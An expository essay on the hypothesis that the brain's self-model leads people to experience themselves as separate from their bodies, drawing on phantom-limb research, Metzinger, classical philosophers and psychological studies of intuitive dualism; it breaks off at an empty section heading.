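# How a self-model could mislead a mind into taking itself to be separate from its body

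## What the hypothesis claims

A phantom limb is an arm or leg that a person still feels after losing it. Many amputees feel the missing hand in a definite position, and some feel that they can open and close it at will. Doctors still do not fully understand the mechanism, according to *Pandora's Box*, a short medical commentary. One explanation is that the brain keeps a model of the body that still includes the missing limb.

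Brain scans fit that explanation. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) followed three adults from before the loss of an arm to up to five years after it. All three felt vivid phantoms. When they tried to move the missing fingers, the region of cortex that had mapped the hand responded much as it had before the operation. The sample is small, and a stable map does not prove that the map produces the phantom, but the brain can evidently keep its representation of a hand for years after an amputation.

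The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, uses phantom limbs to introduce a broader idea. He describes Philip, a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, whose phantom left arm had felt frozen for years. Philip placed his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been, and tried to move both hands. The phantom moved, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. Since the arm did not exist, only the information reaching the brain's model of it had changed.

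The hypothesis extends this explanation from the arm to the whole person. A brain keeps a self-model, which is a simplified model of the creature it belongs to, including the creature's body, position and mental activity. According to the hypothesis, people experience themselves as their self-model depicts them, which is as separate from their bodies.

### Three claims

The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

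1. The self that a person experiences is the content of a self-model.
2. The model misdescribes how the self is related to the body.
3. The person cannot discover the misdescription from the inside.

In the opening claim, "content" means what a representation depicts, as opposed to what carries it. A street map's carrier is paper, and its content is a town. For Metzinger, the carrier of the experienced self is a pattern of brain activity, and the content is the person as he or she seems to be. Metzinger also concludes, more strongly, that selves do not exist. Newen (2018), in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind*, objects that this does not follow. A speaker who says "I am hungry" is talking about a living organism, since a model cannot be hungry. The brain also constructs the experience of a table, but that is no reason to doubt that the table exists. Newen's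 objection counts against the stronger conclusion more than against the opening claim, which concerns how the self appears and leaves open what "I" refers to.

A self-model could produce the experienced self and still describe it accurately, so the hypothesis must also claim that the model misdescribes the self. The phantom limb is an imperfect analogy for this error. A phantom limb adds a part that the body lacks, whereas the self-model is supposed to go wrong mainly by leaving things out, such as the brain processes on which thinking depends. A phantom arm also feels thoroughly bodily, so although it shows that a model can determine what a person feels, it gives no reason to expect that the person will feel separate from the body.

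The amputee can see that the arm is gone. Someone who wonders about the self as a whole has no such easy check, because looking inward relies on the same self-model whose accuracy is in doubt. Metzinger calls the underlying condition transparency, meaning that the user of a representation cannot recognise it as one and so takes its content for reality. Knowledge from outside, such as from a neuroscience textbook, may correct the belief without changing the experience, just as knowing that his arm was gone did not make Philip's phantom vanish.

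### Four senses of "separate"

People who feel or believe that they are separate from their bodies may have any of four things in mind.

People who say they are separate from their bodies may mean that they are located somewhere else. Metzinger cites a woman training for a marathon who felt, after twelve or thirteen miles, that she was above the treetops, watching herself run.

People who take themselves to be separate from their bodies may mean that they are a distinct thing that owns or runs the body. Ordinary speech often implies this. In *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, the cognitive scientist Matan Mazor (2025) gives the example "my brain is playing tricks on me", which treats the brain and "me" as two separate parties. Mazor compares the underlying picture to the Pixar film *Inside Out*, with a small person sitting in the head, watching the world on a screen and working the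 controls.

A third possibility is that people take themselves not to be made of physical stuff. Someone may accept everything a doctor says about nerves and brain activity and still think the pain itself must be something else. Mazor admits to a similar intuition, that experience cannot be reduced to electrical signals.

Finally, they may mean that they could exist without the body. In Plato's *Phaedo*, which Mazor quotes, Socrates, about to be executed, tells his friend Crito to "say that you are burying my body only". A related but weaker feeling is that one could have been born with an entirely different body and still been oneself.

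These beliefs often occur together, but none of the first three entails all the others. A driver is distinct from the car and controls it, but is just as physical. A person can think that consciousness is non-physical and also that it ends at death. Descartes held that the mind needs no place, in which case it cannot float above the bed. Explaining why someone feels located near the ceiling therefore does not explain why anyone believes in an immaterial soul, unless a further step connects the two. Each mechanism proposed for the belief in a separate self has to be judged by which of the four senses it explains.

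### What a self-model is for

To reach for a cup, a brain has to take account of where the arm is, how long it is and how it will move. The brain's working model of the body's shape, position and movement is called the body schema. In *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*, Vallar (2024) recounts that the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes made the term influential in 1911. They wrote that people are always building up "a postural model of ourselves which constantly changes", and that the brain compares each new posture with this model. Their evidence came from patients with brain damage. Some could say exactly which spot on the hand the examiner had touched but had no idea where the hand was. At least one other knew that something had touched him but could not say where. Head and Holmes inferred that the brain keeps more than one such schema.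 They also noticed that the model can extend beyond the skin, and suggested that a woman's sense of location may extend to the feather in her hat.

The self-model includes the body schema, among other things. Metzinger describes it as a tool an organism uses to control itself as a whole, and stresses that it need not be conscious. His example is a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving and recording the results. After losing part of a leg, it revised its model and learned to limp. He calls the conscious part of the human self-model the phenomenal self-model.

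There is also a general argument that control requires a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), published a proof titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The neuroscientist Anil Seth applies the idea to brains in *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*. An animal stays alive by keeping quantities such as blood pressure and blood sugar within limits. To do so it must counter whatever would push them outside those limits, and according to this argument it must therefore contain a model of the system it controls, which includes its own body.

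The theorem proves less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, and that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform their tasks without any apparent model. Their own, weaker result is that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though these may be trivial. Even when a system regulates its own internal state, the model in their theorem is a model of its surroundings. The mathematics alone therefore does not guarantee that a creature has a self-model. Seth also allows for simple regulators, and argues that explicit modelling is useful where one signal can have many causes. Many bodily signals are of this kind. For example, pressure on the palm may mean that the hand has moved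 against a table or that something has moved against the hand. Clinical cases, such as phantom limbs and the patients of Head and Holmes, are stronger evidence that humans have a self-model.

A model built for control needs to be only as accurate as control requires. Mazor makes this point about the body schema, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano starts from it in his theory that the brain keeps a similarly rough model of its own attention. The stored model of the hand is one example of such inaccuracy. According to *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, a systematic review, this model systematically distorts the hand's size and shape, so that people judge their hands to be broader and shorter than they are. The review treats how skilled movement can rely on such a model as an open question.

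Newen argues, on the other side, that the brain uses a great deal of energy to represent its owner, and that evolution would hardly have preserved this if the result were not roughly right. The two points are compatible if selection for usefulness corrects some features of the model more than others. An animal that is wrong about where its leg is will fall over, but being wrong about what its mind is made of will not affect how it walks. On this reasoning, lasting errors should be more likely about the self's nature than about its location.

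### Prediction, error and precision

Several accounts of the self-model rely on predictive processing, which Wiese and Metzinger (2017) outline in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*. On this view, the brain constantly estimates the state of the world and of the body, and uses these estimates to predict the signals from the senses. The difference between the predicted and actual signals is the prediction error. The brain can reduce this error by revising its estimates, which is perception, or by moving the body so that the input matches the prediction, which is action. This happens at many levels at once, from fleeting details to general expectations that change slowly.

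Precision is the reliability that the brain assigns to a signal or a prediction, formally the inverse of the variance. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Putting predictive processing, body, and world together again*, likens it to the size of a signal's error bars, with smaller bars meaning higher precision. Errors deserve more attention when the signal is more reliable, so a glimpse at dusk should change a person's mind less than a clear view at noon.

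In the simplest case, where both sources of information follow a bell curve, the new estimate is the old one plus a share of the prediction error. That share is the signal's precision divided by the total precision, where precision is the inverse of variance. Suppose the brain expects the hand to be at a certain point, and the eyes place it 10 centimetres to the right. If the expectation has a variance of 4 and the visual signal a variance of 1, their precisions are 0.25 and 1. The signal's share is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the estimate moves 8 centimetres. If the variances were swapped, it would move only 2 centimetres, so the same conflict can lead the brain to rely mostly on the eyes or mostly on its expectation.

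Metzinger suggests that in people with a phantom hand, the brain keeps issuing and monitoring commands to the missing hand, and that no signal comes back to contradict them. In these terms, the prediction that the hand is moving produces no error. Philip's phantom had stopped moving, and the mirror gave him a visual signal that it was moving.

Predictive processing is a proposal about what the brain computes. Wiese and Metzinger describe it as a framework that is still being developed and has some disputed features. One of these is the idea that the brain has no direct access to the world or the body and must infer both. To illustrate this idea, they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of someone locked in the control room of a giant robot who has to steer it using its sensors. The story illustrates the brain's problem well, but it puts a little person in the head, which is the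 picture a theory of the self-model has to explain. The three claims of the hypothesis do not depend on predictive processing.

### Ibn Sina, Descartes and Hume

Philosophers argued about the separate self long before the idea of a self-model. Around 1027 the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina, known in Latin as Avicenna, asked readers to imagine being created all at once, fully formed, and hovering in the air or in a void. This floating man sees nothing, does not feel the air, and has his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Ibn Sina held that the man would still affirm his own existence, but without affirming any limb, heart or brain, or any length, width or depth. He concluded that the self must be distinct from the body, since "what is affirmed is distinct from what is not affirmed" (translated by Adamson and Benevich, 2018, in *The Thought Experimental Method*). A shorter version in Avicenna's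 *Selections on the Floating Man* gives the principle as "What is itself the unknown is not the known."

Critics reply that a person can affirm that Cicero existed without affirming that Tully did, although Cicero and Tully were the same man. Likewise, the floating man's soul may be his body without his knowing it. Adamson and Benevich answer that Ibn Sina relied on a theory of knowledge according to which anyone who properly grasps the essence of a thing grasps everything that belongs to that essence. The argument therefore depends on that theory. If the theory is true, and the floating man properly grasps his essence without grasping any connection to a body, then such a connection is not part of his essence.

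Descartes reached a similar conclusion. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he found that he could suppose that he had no body and that there was no world, but not that he did not exist, because to doubt is to think and whatever thinks must exist. He concluded that he was a substance whose whole nature is to think, which needs no place and depends on no material thing. Philosophers still dispute whether that conclusion follows. Later, in the *Sixth Meditation*, he argued that God could create separately any two things that Descartes clearly and distinctly understood apart from each other, so that he was "really distinct from my body, and can exist without it". He added that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts, so losing an arm takes nothing from the mind.

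In the same text, Descartes denied that he was in his body as a sailor is in a ship. A sailor sees that the hull has broken, whereas a person whose body is injured feels pain, and Descartes took this as a sign that mind and body are closely intermingled. The philosopher Colin Chamberlain notes that, for Descartes, bodily awareness even tempts people to judge, falsely, that they cannot exist apart from their bodies. The self-model hypothesis sets out to explain the opposite error. Ordinary experience seems to encourage both judgments, so the hypothesis has to explain why people take themselves to be separate from their bodies without denying that they also feel united with them.

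Ibn Sina and Descartes both thought that a person can be aware of himself without being aware of his organs. A defender of the hypothesis can agree, but explain this by saying that the self-model does not represent the organs. Their absence from self-awareness would then not show whether the self could exist without them.

David Hume doubted that we have a self apart from our perceptions. In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reported that when he looked into himself he always found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and never anything that had the perceptions: "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." He concluded that people are bundles of perceptions in perpetual flux. He thought they believe otherwise because the mind passes so smoothly along a series of related perceptions that it mistakes the series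 for one unchanging thing. When it notices the changes, it invents a soul, self or substance to disguise them. Hume thought that reflection corrects this mistake only for a while.

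## The belief in a separate self and explanations that need no self-model

Ibn Sina, Descartes and Hume could each examine only their own minds. Psychologists have since asked many thousands of people, some only five years old, about minds and bodies. The answers vary a good deal with the wording, partly because different questions measure different senses of "separate".

### Direct questions

Someone who hesitates to call consciousness physical may simply be unsure what "physical" means. Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, allowed for this by having participants rate the same statements about consciousness and digestion. The statements covered whether each consists of something physical, needs a physical basis, can be produced by a physical basis alone, and interacts with the physical world. Participants generally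 treated digestion as physical but gave mixed judgments about consciousness, so the word itself was not the source of their hesitation. People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to treat consciousness as non-physical. The statements about what consciousness consists of measure whether people think the mind is made of non-physical stuff, while those about whether it needs a physical basis come closer to measuring whether people think it could exist without a body.

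Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013) surveyed 850 people online for *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* and found that those who held dualist views also tended to be religious and to believe in an afterlife and in the paranormal. A direct answer to a question about mind and body may therefore repeat what someone learned in church or at school, and reveal little about how that person's own mind seems from the inside.

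Open questions are less likely to prompt particular answers. Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 people to say in their own words what consciousness is. Only 10% described something mystical that transcends the physical world, and only 5% described an inner voice or inner being. Only twelve people mentioned the brain or neurons, so physicalism hardly came up either. Graziano and Christian warn that such answers do not reveal beliefs, because people might well have agreed with a spiritual description if offered one. The answers do suggest that most people can talk about consciousness without taking a position on what it is made of.

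Scientists who reject dualism still write sentences that imply it. Mudrik and Maoz, in *Me & My Brain*, describe a "double-subject fallacy" in neuroscientific texts, which treat the brain and the whole person as two subjects that can be in different states of mind, as in "my brain knew before I did." This wording implies that the self is a distinct thing that owns a brain. It is weak evidence that the writers believe this, though, because people can use wording whose implications they reject, as astronomers do when they talk about sunrise.

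### Copying a hamster

Thought experiments can reveal intuitions that people would not state as opinions. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed children aged five and six a machine that appeared to copy whatever was placed inside it. According to Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, the experimenters introduced a live hamster and told the children that it had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. The children then gave the hamster something to remember by showing it a picture, whispering their names in its ear and tickling it. The machine flashed and buzzed, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to produce a second hamster that looked just like the first.

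The children thought that more of the physical features had carried over than the memories. In a second study, children thought a hamster's memories were less likely to carry over than events recorded by a digital camera, which counts against the explanation that they doubted a machine could copy any record of past events. In another study, naming the first hamster made children even less likely to think that the copy had the original's memories.

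Forstmann and Burgmer turned the demonstration into a written story for adults. In the story, future scientists scan a hamster called Jimmy, molecule by molecule, and build a perfect copy. Participants learned six physical facts about Jimmy, for example that he has a limp, and six mental ones, for example that he is afraid of a cruel lab intern. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each fact was true of the copy. The 98 participants' ratings averaged 5.77 for the physical facts and 3.91 for the mental ones.

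The gap is large, but the midpoint of the scale, 4, meant "undecided". On average, these adults were unsure whether the copy had Jimmy's mind, rather than denying that it did. Their answers about the mental facts were also more spread out than their answers about the physical ones.

In later experiments, the gap grew when the experimenters gave participants a second task to occupy them or encouraged them to think intuitively. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that dualism is people's default, which they correct with effort. This conclusion fits less easily with another of their results, that the gap shrank when the machine rebuilt the animal from its own original molecules instead of new ones. If people pictured the mind as immaterial, the origin of the molecules should hardly matter. Forstmann and Burgmer attribute the result to essentialism, the belief that each thing has a hidden quality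 that makes it what it is and that no copy can have.

The hamster studies come closest to measuring whether people think the mind is more than the body's physical make-up, but the answers also reflect other beliefs. For example, one of the mental facts was that Jimmy vividly remembers his sister. A thorough physicalist might say that the copy does not remember her, since it has never met her and only seems to remember.

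### Minds after death

Belief in life after death varies widely between countries. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*, which uses survey data from 202,898 people, reports that 95% of the population holds this belief in Indonesia and 21% in Japan. People can believe in life after death without believing in a separate self, because some religions teach that the body itself will rise again. Researchers who want to know whether people think a mind can exist without its body therefore ask them which of a dead person's states continue.

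In the largest such study, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues gave 10,195 people in 24 countries a short story about Bill, whose grandmother has just died in hospital. Depending on the version, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, or a priest or similar figure tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered yes or no to six questions about her. Overall, 59% said that she still loves Bill, 42% that she still wants to talk to him, 42% that she still knows his favourite food, 33% that she can hear his voice, and 5% that she can be hungry.

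Researchers have usually taken the gap between people's answers about love and hunger as a sign of dualism. People who said that love continues after death but hunger doesn't do seem to think that some of the mind can outlast the body. But in 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was that all six states had stopped. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

*Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, by Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, reports the same gap in six populations, including non-Western societies, but most people gave mostly non-dualist answers. The paper proposes that the default is "intuitive materialism", on which the mind stops when the body dies. The dispute is about which comparison matters. Almost everywhere, people are more likely to say that mental states continue after death than that bodily ones do, but these studies suggest that most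 people do not think the mind as a whole survives.

Religion accounts for only part of the gap. Hoogeveen and colleagues estimate that the most religious participants said yes to mental states about 43% more often than to bodily ones, and the least religious about 17% more often. Mentioning God raised the number of yes answers by about 10% for both mental and bodily states. Only 5.8% of participants contradicted themselves outright by rejecting an afterlife while saying that some state continued.

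The yes answers need careful interpretation. Eleven percent of participants, and 42% of those in India, said the dead grandmother still had a functioning brain. In Japan, 75% said she still loves Bill, although the 22-country survey found that only a fifth of Japanese people believe in life after death. The two samples differ, and some participants had heard a religious version of the story, but the gap is large enough to suggest that "she still loves him" can express something other than a belief that she survived death, perhaps loyalty to her.

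Hoogeveen and colleagues also showed participants pairs of circles representing mind and body, some separate and some overlapping to different degrees, and asked which pair fitted them best. Participants' choices did not predict the size of the gap between mental and bodily states. These two established measures of dualism therefore seem to measure different things. Hodge (2008) had already argued in *Descartes' Mistake* that afterlife beliefs do not fit the view that people are natural Cartesians.

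### A place where experience happens

In everyday life, people do not seem to think of themselves as located outside their bodies. *The Cartesian Folk Theater* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2021) reviews earlier studies of where people place themselves. In one, Bertossa and colleagues conducted interviews in which 83% of participants, including blind people, located the "I-that-perceives" at a precise point inside the head. The sense of being outside the body occurs mostly in unusual states, such as out-of-body experiences, which are covered in a separate section below.

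A self inside the head could still be something distinct from the rest of the person, like a spectator in a theatre. Daniel Dennett used the term "Cartesian Theater" for the idea that the brain's results come together at a single place where experience happens. To test whether ordinary people accept this idea, Forstmann and Burgmer asked 401 people to colour the parts of a brain outline that contribute to their consciousness. Of these, 92.4% coloured a single connected patch, usually towards the front.

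That is weak evidence that people believe in a theatre, because 89.4% also coloured a single patch when asked about controlling their movements. The difference between these figures was not statistically significant, and the patch for consciousness was larger on average, covering 26% of the brain compared with 18% for movement. People may assume that each job has its own part of the brain. Later studies in the series provide better evidence. In one, participants thought that consciously experiencing a sight or sound takes up less of the brain than analysing it does. In another, they thought that part of the experience comes after the brain has finished its analysis. These answers suggest a picture in which the brain prepares a result and something then receives it.

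These questions come closest to measuring the belief that the self is a distinct thing that uses the body, but they do not quite measure it. Forstmann and Burgmer deliberately defined the belief they studied so that it leaves open whether there is an inner observer. Also, someone who locates the mind in a small part of the brain is still locating it in something physical.

### First reactions

The speed of people's judgments can help show whether dualism is a first reaction or a considered view. In *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, Cruz and Mata (2026) asked people whether mental phenomena come from the brain or from the soul or spirit. For falling in love, quick judgments leaned more towards the soul and slow ones more towards the brain. For reading a map, speed made no such difference. The more strongly people associated a phenomenon with first-person experience, the more they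 attributed it to the soul or spirit. They also thought science could better explain phenomena that came from the brain, so their intuitions affected what they expected of psychology.

This need not contradict Barrett and colleagues' finding of no dualist default, because the two studies measured different beliefs. Cruz and Mata asked about what the mind is made of or comes from, while Barrett and colleagues asked about what it can survive. A person may feel that love comes from something other than the brain and still assume that it ends at death.

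Small cues also affect whether people see a mind as separate from its body. Chudek and colleagues (2014) showed people, some of them in Fiji, an animation that could be interpreted this way. The share who did so rose from 10% to 70% when the researchers varied cues such as salient eyes, which implies that the same people could easily have seen the animation either way. Fijians with more Western schooling gave fewer dualist interpretations, so Western teaching is unlikely to be the source of the idea. The researchers conclude that such interpretations emerge early and everywhere.

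The belief to be explained is therefore more limited than the phrase "natural-born dualists" suggests. People readily think of minds as distinct from bodies, especially when they answer quickly and when the mental state is strongly felt. Many do not keep to this view, and of those who do, only some apply it to every sense of "separate". Three well-known explanations of this tendency do not require the brain's model of its own body or mind to be wrong.

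### Two ways of predicting a person

The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed an explanation that Iris Berent, a cognitive psychologist, later developed. It starts from two kinds of prediction. People use intuitive physics, which deals with size, weight and movement, to predict how a ball will roll down a hill. They use intuitive psychology, which deals with beliefs and desires, to predict which aisle a shopper will turn into. Both work well without training in physics or psychology.

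People apply both intuitive physics and intuitive psychology to human beings. A person pushed off a wall falls as a sack of flour would, but the same person also climbs the wall because he wants an apple and believes there is one on the other side. Intuitive physics doesn't include desires, and intuitive psychology doesn't treat them as having a weight or a position. Since neither system describes how physical and mental causes are connected, a person seems to be two things, a body and a mind. It is then easy to imagine a body to which intuitive psychology no longer applies, such as a corpse, or an agent to which intuitive physics does not apply, such as a ghost.

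Bloom and Berent treat this impression as a by-product. In Mazor's summary of their view, dualism has no function of its own, although keeping the two systems apart is mostly useful. The account explains why children who have never heard of Descartes doubt that a copy of a hamster has the original's memories, and why adults in Forstmann and Burgmer's studies had doubts only about things they thought had a mind. The last step of the account is the weakest. A kettle can be described as a lump of metal or as a device for boiling water, yet nobody concludes that it is two objects. Bloom and Berent therefore have to hold that descriptions of beliefs and descriptions of weight conflict more sharply than these two do, so that people assign them to different things.

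Berent has also tried to explain why people's answers are so inconsistent. In *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, Berent (2024) treats dualism as a bias that can give way to other biases. One of these is essentialism, which Forstmann and Burgmer also invoke. According to Berent, people tend to think that a creature's body contains whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. When people imagine the dead, both biases operate at once, so they picture the dead as having no bodies and yet needing food, drink and possessions.

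Berent applies the idea to two stories that philosophers use to argue about consciousness. In one, a zombie has a body exactly like a normal person's but no experience. Many people find they can imagine this, and some philosophers take it as evidence that experience is not physical. Berent answers that intuitive dualism would make a zombie easy to imagine whatever consciousness is, because the story leads people to compare a mind with a body. Berent did not test this with participants, and says that the argument alone does not favor either explanation.

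The other story is about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about how the brain processes colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room, she sees a red rose. Most people agree that she gains something important. According to a familiar argument, she already knew all the physical facts, so whatever she gains must be beyond them. Berent reasoned that if people's intuitions followed this argument, those who found her experience more significant would think it less physical.

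Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, first reported the experiments. In one, 57 participants compared Mary with Susan, an artist with a superb feel for colour who takes a crash course in the science of it. They rated how transformative each woman's new experience was and how likely it was to show up in a scan of her brain. They rated Mary's seeing red as transformative and likely to show up, and Susan's new knowledge as neither. The more transformative people thought an experience was, the more they expected it to show up, which is the reverse of what the philosophical argument would predict.

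Another experiment, with 29 participants, kept the rose and changed only whether Mary noticed it. In one version, the rose appeared for a fraction of a second, too briefly for her to be conscious of it, but it still affected her later behaviour. In the other, she saw it clearly. Participants thought that only the conscious experience was transformative, and that it was more likely than the unconscious one to show up in her brain.

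These experiments are small, and a question about brain scans does not cover every sense of "physical". Someone who thinks that the redness of red is non-physical can still expect a scanner to detect something whenever Mary sees red, even if it cannot detect the redness itself. The results do show that people do not imagine seeing as happening without the brain, which is evidence against the idea that they think experience can exist without the body. They leave open whether people think experience is made of something non-physical.

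Berent explains the pattern by proposing that people judge knowledge to be less bodily than perception. We see with our eyes, but knowing a fact doesn't seem to involve any part of the body. In a related study, *How to Tell a Dualist? (2023)*, participants judged which of a person's traits would appear in an exact replica of the body and which would appear in the afterlife. They expected knowledge, such as knowing good from bad, to be more likely than sensations, movements or emotions to appear only in the afterlife. They also expected inborn traits to be more likely to appear in the afterlife. Dualism alone does not predict this, and Berent attributes it to essentialism.

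An explanation that lets one bias override another can fit almost any result unless it specifies beforehand which bias will be stronger. Berent's work on Mary did this by predicting the direction of the correlation. This is less true of the afterlife studies, where the bodiless traits of the dead count as evidence of dualism and their bodily traits as evidence of essentialism.

If dualism comes from intuitive psychology, people who rely less on intuitive psychology should be less dualist. Neither the fear of death nor, on the face of it, a concern for reputation leads to this prediction so directly. Researchers have long associated autism with difficulty working out what other people believe and want. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that when Berent compared autistic and neurotypical people, only the neurotypical participants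 thought a person's thoughts would persist in the afterlife. Autistic participants tied thoughts more closely to the body. This is the best evidence for the account, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much weight they give to what others expect them to say.

Cruz and Mata's results are harder to explain by intuitive psychology. Berent found that people treat knowledge as more detached from the body than perception, but in Cruz and Mata's study, people attributed falling in love to the soul more than they did reading a map, and the strength of the felt experience predicted the difference. Responses to the story about Bill's grandmother fit this pattern, since more people thought her love had survived than thought her knowledge had. Part of the conflict may come from the questions, because asking whether something shows up on a scan is different from asking where it comes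 from. But intuitive psychology is mainly a way of understanding other people from outside, so it gives no obvious reason why a state should seem less physical the more strongly one feels it oneself. Theories that trace the belief to how people represent their own minds, such as Michael Graziano's theory of a simplified model of attention, could at least offer a reason based on those representations.

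### The fear of death

The cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker started from a different fact, that human beings know they will die. According to Mazor's summary, Becker thought belief in an immaterial soul evolved as a way of coping with this knowledge. The idea that the mind might outlast the body would be very attractive to a creature that foresees its own death. On this account the belief has a function, whereas Bloom and Berent treat it as a side effect.

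The explanation applies most directly to the belief that the self can exist without the body. If it is right, this belief should grow stronger when death feels close, and people should hold it more firmly about themselves and those they love than about strangers. Neither prediction follows from a conflict between intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, because that conflict is the same for every person, however close they are to death. As support, Mazor points out that the *Phaedo*, in which Socrates is about to be executed, is one of the oldest written statements of dualism. But one dialogue is only an illustration, and Plato had literary reasons for the setting. A condemned man is also a natural person to discuss immortality with.

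Some of the evidence above is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the idea, in which the wish to survive is enough to produce the belief. The most common answer about Bill's grandmother, given by about 39% of the participants, was that everything had stopped. They accepted this unwelcome conclusion, at least about a woman in a story. A defender could reply that a fictional stranger hardly arouses the fear in question. The defender could add that participants were much more willing to say that she still loved her grandson than that she was still hungry, and that her love is what a grieving family would most want to keep.

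The fear of death also cannot explain where the idea of a mind without a body comes from. People may welcome a belief because they wish it were true, but they must first be able to make sense of it. Comfort does not require a separate self either, since a promise that the body will be restored is as consoling as a promise that the soul will leave it. Finally, the fear of death explains little about beliefs that do not concern anyone's survival. Believing that a copied hamster has forgotten being tickled, or that seeing red is something other than brain activity, does not relieve anyone's fear of dying.

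### Dualism as a social signal

Mazor observes that these explanations, and Graziano's, all assume that people benefit from holding dualist beliefs, or at least from having the mental machinery that leads to them. Mazor proposes instead that people benefit from expressing these beliefs.

Mazor begins with moral judgment, arguing that people rely on three intuitions about the mind when they decide how to treat one another. The first, that experience is more than a physical process, helps to determine who matters. Descartes, who thought that animals had no souls, wrote to the philosopher Henry More that this view absolved people of "any suspicion of crime" when they killed or ate animals. Another intuition, that one could have been someone else, helps people to be fair. John Rawls asked his readers to choose the principles of a just society as if they did not know their own sex, talents or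 place in it, and Mazor suggests that this appeals to the idea that one's point of view could have belonged to a different body.

The last intuition, that people control their actions in a way that goes beyond brain activity, supports judgments of blame. Mazor's example is William Quick, a British nurse tried in 1973 for assaulting a patient. The court eventually accepted the defence that Quick had acted involuntarily because of low blood sugar. Physically, Quick's brain was responsible for his actions whether or not they were voluntary. Mazor thinks people find it easier to distinguish an act of the person from a malfunction of the body if they imagine a driver inside. Mazor claims only that people use these intuitions in practice, not that morality ought to depend on them.

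A society of dualists might cooperate better, but that alone would not keep dualism going, because a lone physicalist with fewer scruples could exploit everyone else and do well. Mazor therefore supposes that people came to believe that dualists are kinder, fairer and readier to take responsibility, and so preferred them as friends and partners. Anyone who wanted to be liked would then have a reason to express dualist views.

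That explains what people say in company, but not why dualism seems true to someone sitting alone, as it does to Mazor. One possible answer is that a preference for dualist partners slowly made dualism hereditary, but Mazor doubts that evolution could have fixed such an abstract belief so quickly. Mazor prefers an answer developed with Lucius Caviola. On this account, people convince themselves first because the easiest way to convince others that you believe something is to believe it. Psychologists call this strategic self-deception, and people do it without knowing why.

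Self-deception sounds paradoxical because the deceiver ought to know the truth. Mazor avoids the paradox by treating the mind as a set of processes that do not share all their information. Some guide behaviour according to its social effects. Another produces people's explanations of themselves without access to the awkward facts, rather like a press secretary who hasn't been told them. Mazor takes laughter as a model. People believe they laugh because something is funny, but they also laugh at their boss's bad jokes out of duty. If they were aware of the social reason, the laugh would sound false and lose its value.

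This leads to predictions that the other explanations do not make. People should judge someone who professes dualism to be warmer and more trustworthy than someone who professes physicalism. They should lean towards dualism when their moral reputation is at stake. They should also be inclined to see consciousness in creatures they already want to protect and to overlook it in those they want to use, whereas the common-sense view is that people first see a creature as conscious and then want to protect it. Mazor and Caviola are testing some of the hypotheses specific to the proposal. Some studies have found that believers in dualism or free will describe themselves as more helpful, but Mazor gives these little weight because participants say, for example, how likely they would be to help a homeless person, and their answers may show only that they want to appear generous.

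The signalling proposal fits Cruz and Mata's finding quite well, because a signal of good character would concern love, which matters morally, but not map-reading, which doesn't. It may even fit the comparison with autistic people, if they are less concerned with managing how others see them. Berent's evidence for the role of intuitive psychology would then also be evidence for signalling, and an experiment would have to vary reputation and mind-reading separately to tell the two explanations apart.

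Children's dualism is harder for this account to explain. Mazor holds that nobody is born a dualist, so by the age of five or six children would have to have absorbed the social advantages of dualism thoroughly enough to apply it to a hamster's memory of being tickled, which has no bearing on anyone's reputation. Adults' mixed answers are also hard to explain. If people had responded to strong pressure to appear dualist by sincerely convincing themselves, physicalist answers should be rarer than they are.

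The first step of the signalling explanation has a deeper gap, because it assumes a dualist intuition already exists. Claiming that pain is more than brain activity can make a person look kind only if people already feel that non-physical pain matters more than physical pain would. Signalling could strengthen and spread that intuition, but something else must have produced it. One possible source is the conflict between intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and another is a misleading model of one's own mind.

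Mazor says that the signalling account does not exclude Becker's, Bloom's or Graziano's, and thinks it likely that all of them are needed. In a combined account, the two ways of predicting people might supply the idea of a mind apart from its body, while the fear of death gives people a reason to hold on to the idea and the good opinion of others gives them a reason to voice it. But if the accounts are combined, evidence for one no longer counts against the rest. A finding that frightened people believe more firmly in the soul, for example, would support Becker's account but would not show how they came by the idea of a soul.

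## Why the self-model is not noticed as a model, and who is misled by it

The explanations based on intuitive psychology, fear and reputation would work even if the brain's model of its owner were perfectly accurate. Metzinger's theory places the error in the model itself. He explains in detail why people take their self-model for a self, but says much less about why that self seems separate from the body, which needs its own explanation.

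### From a model to a self

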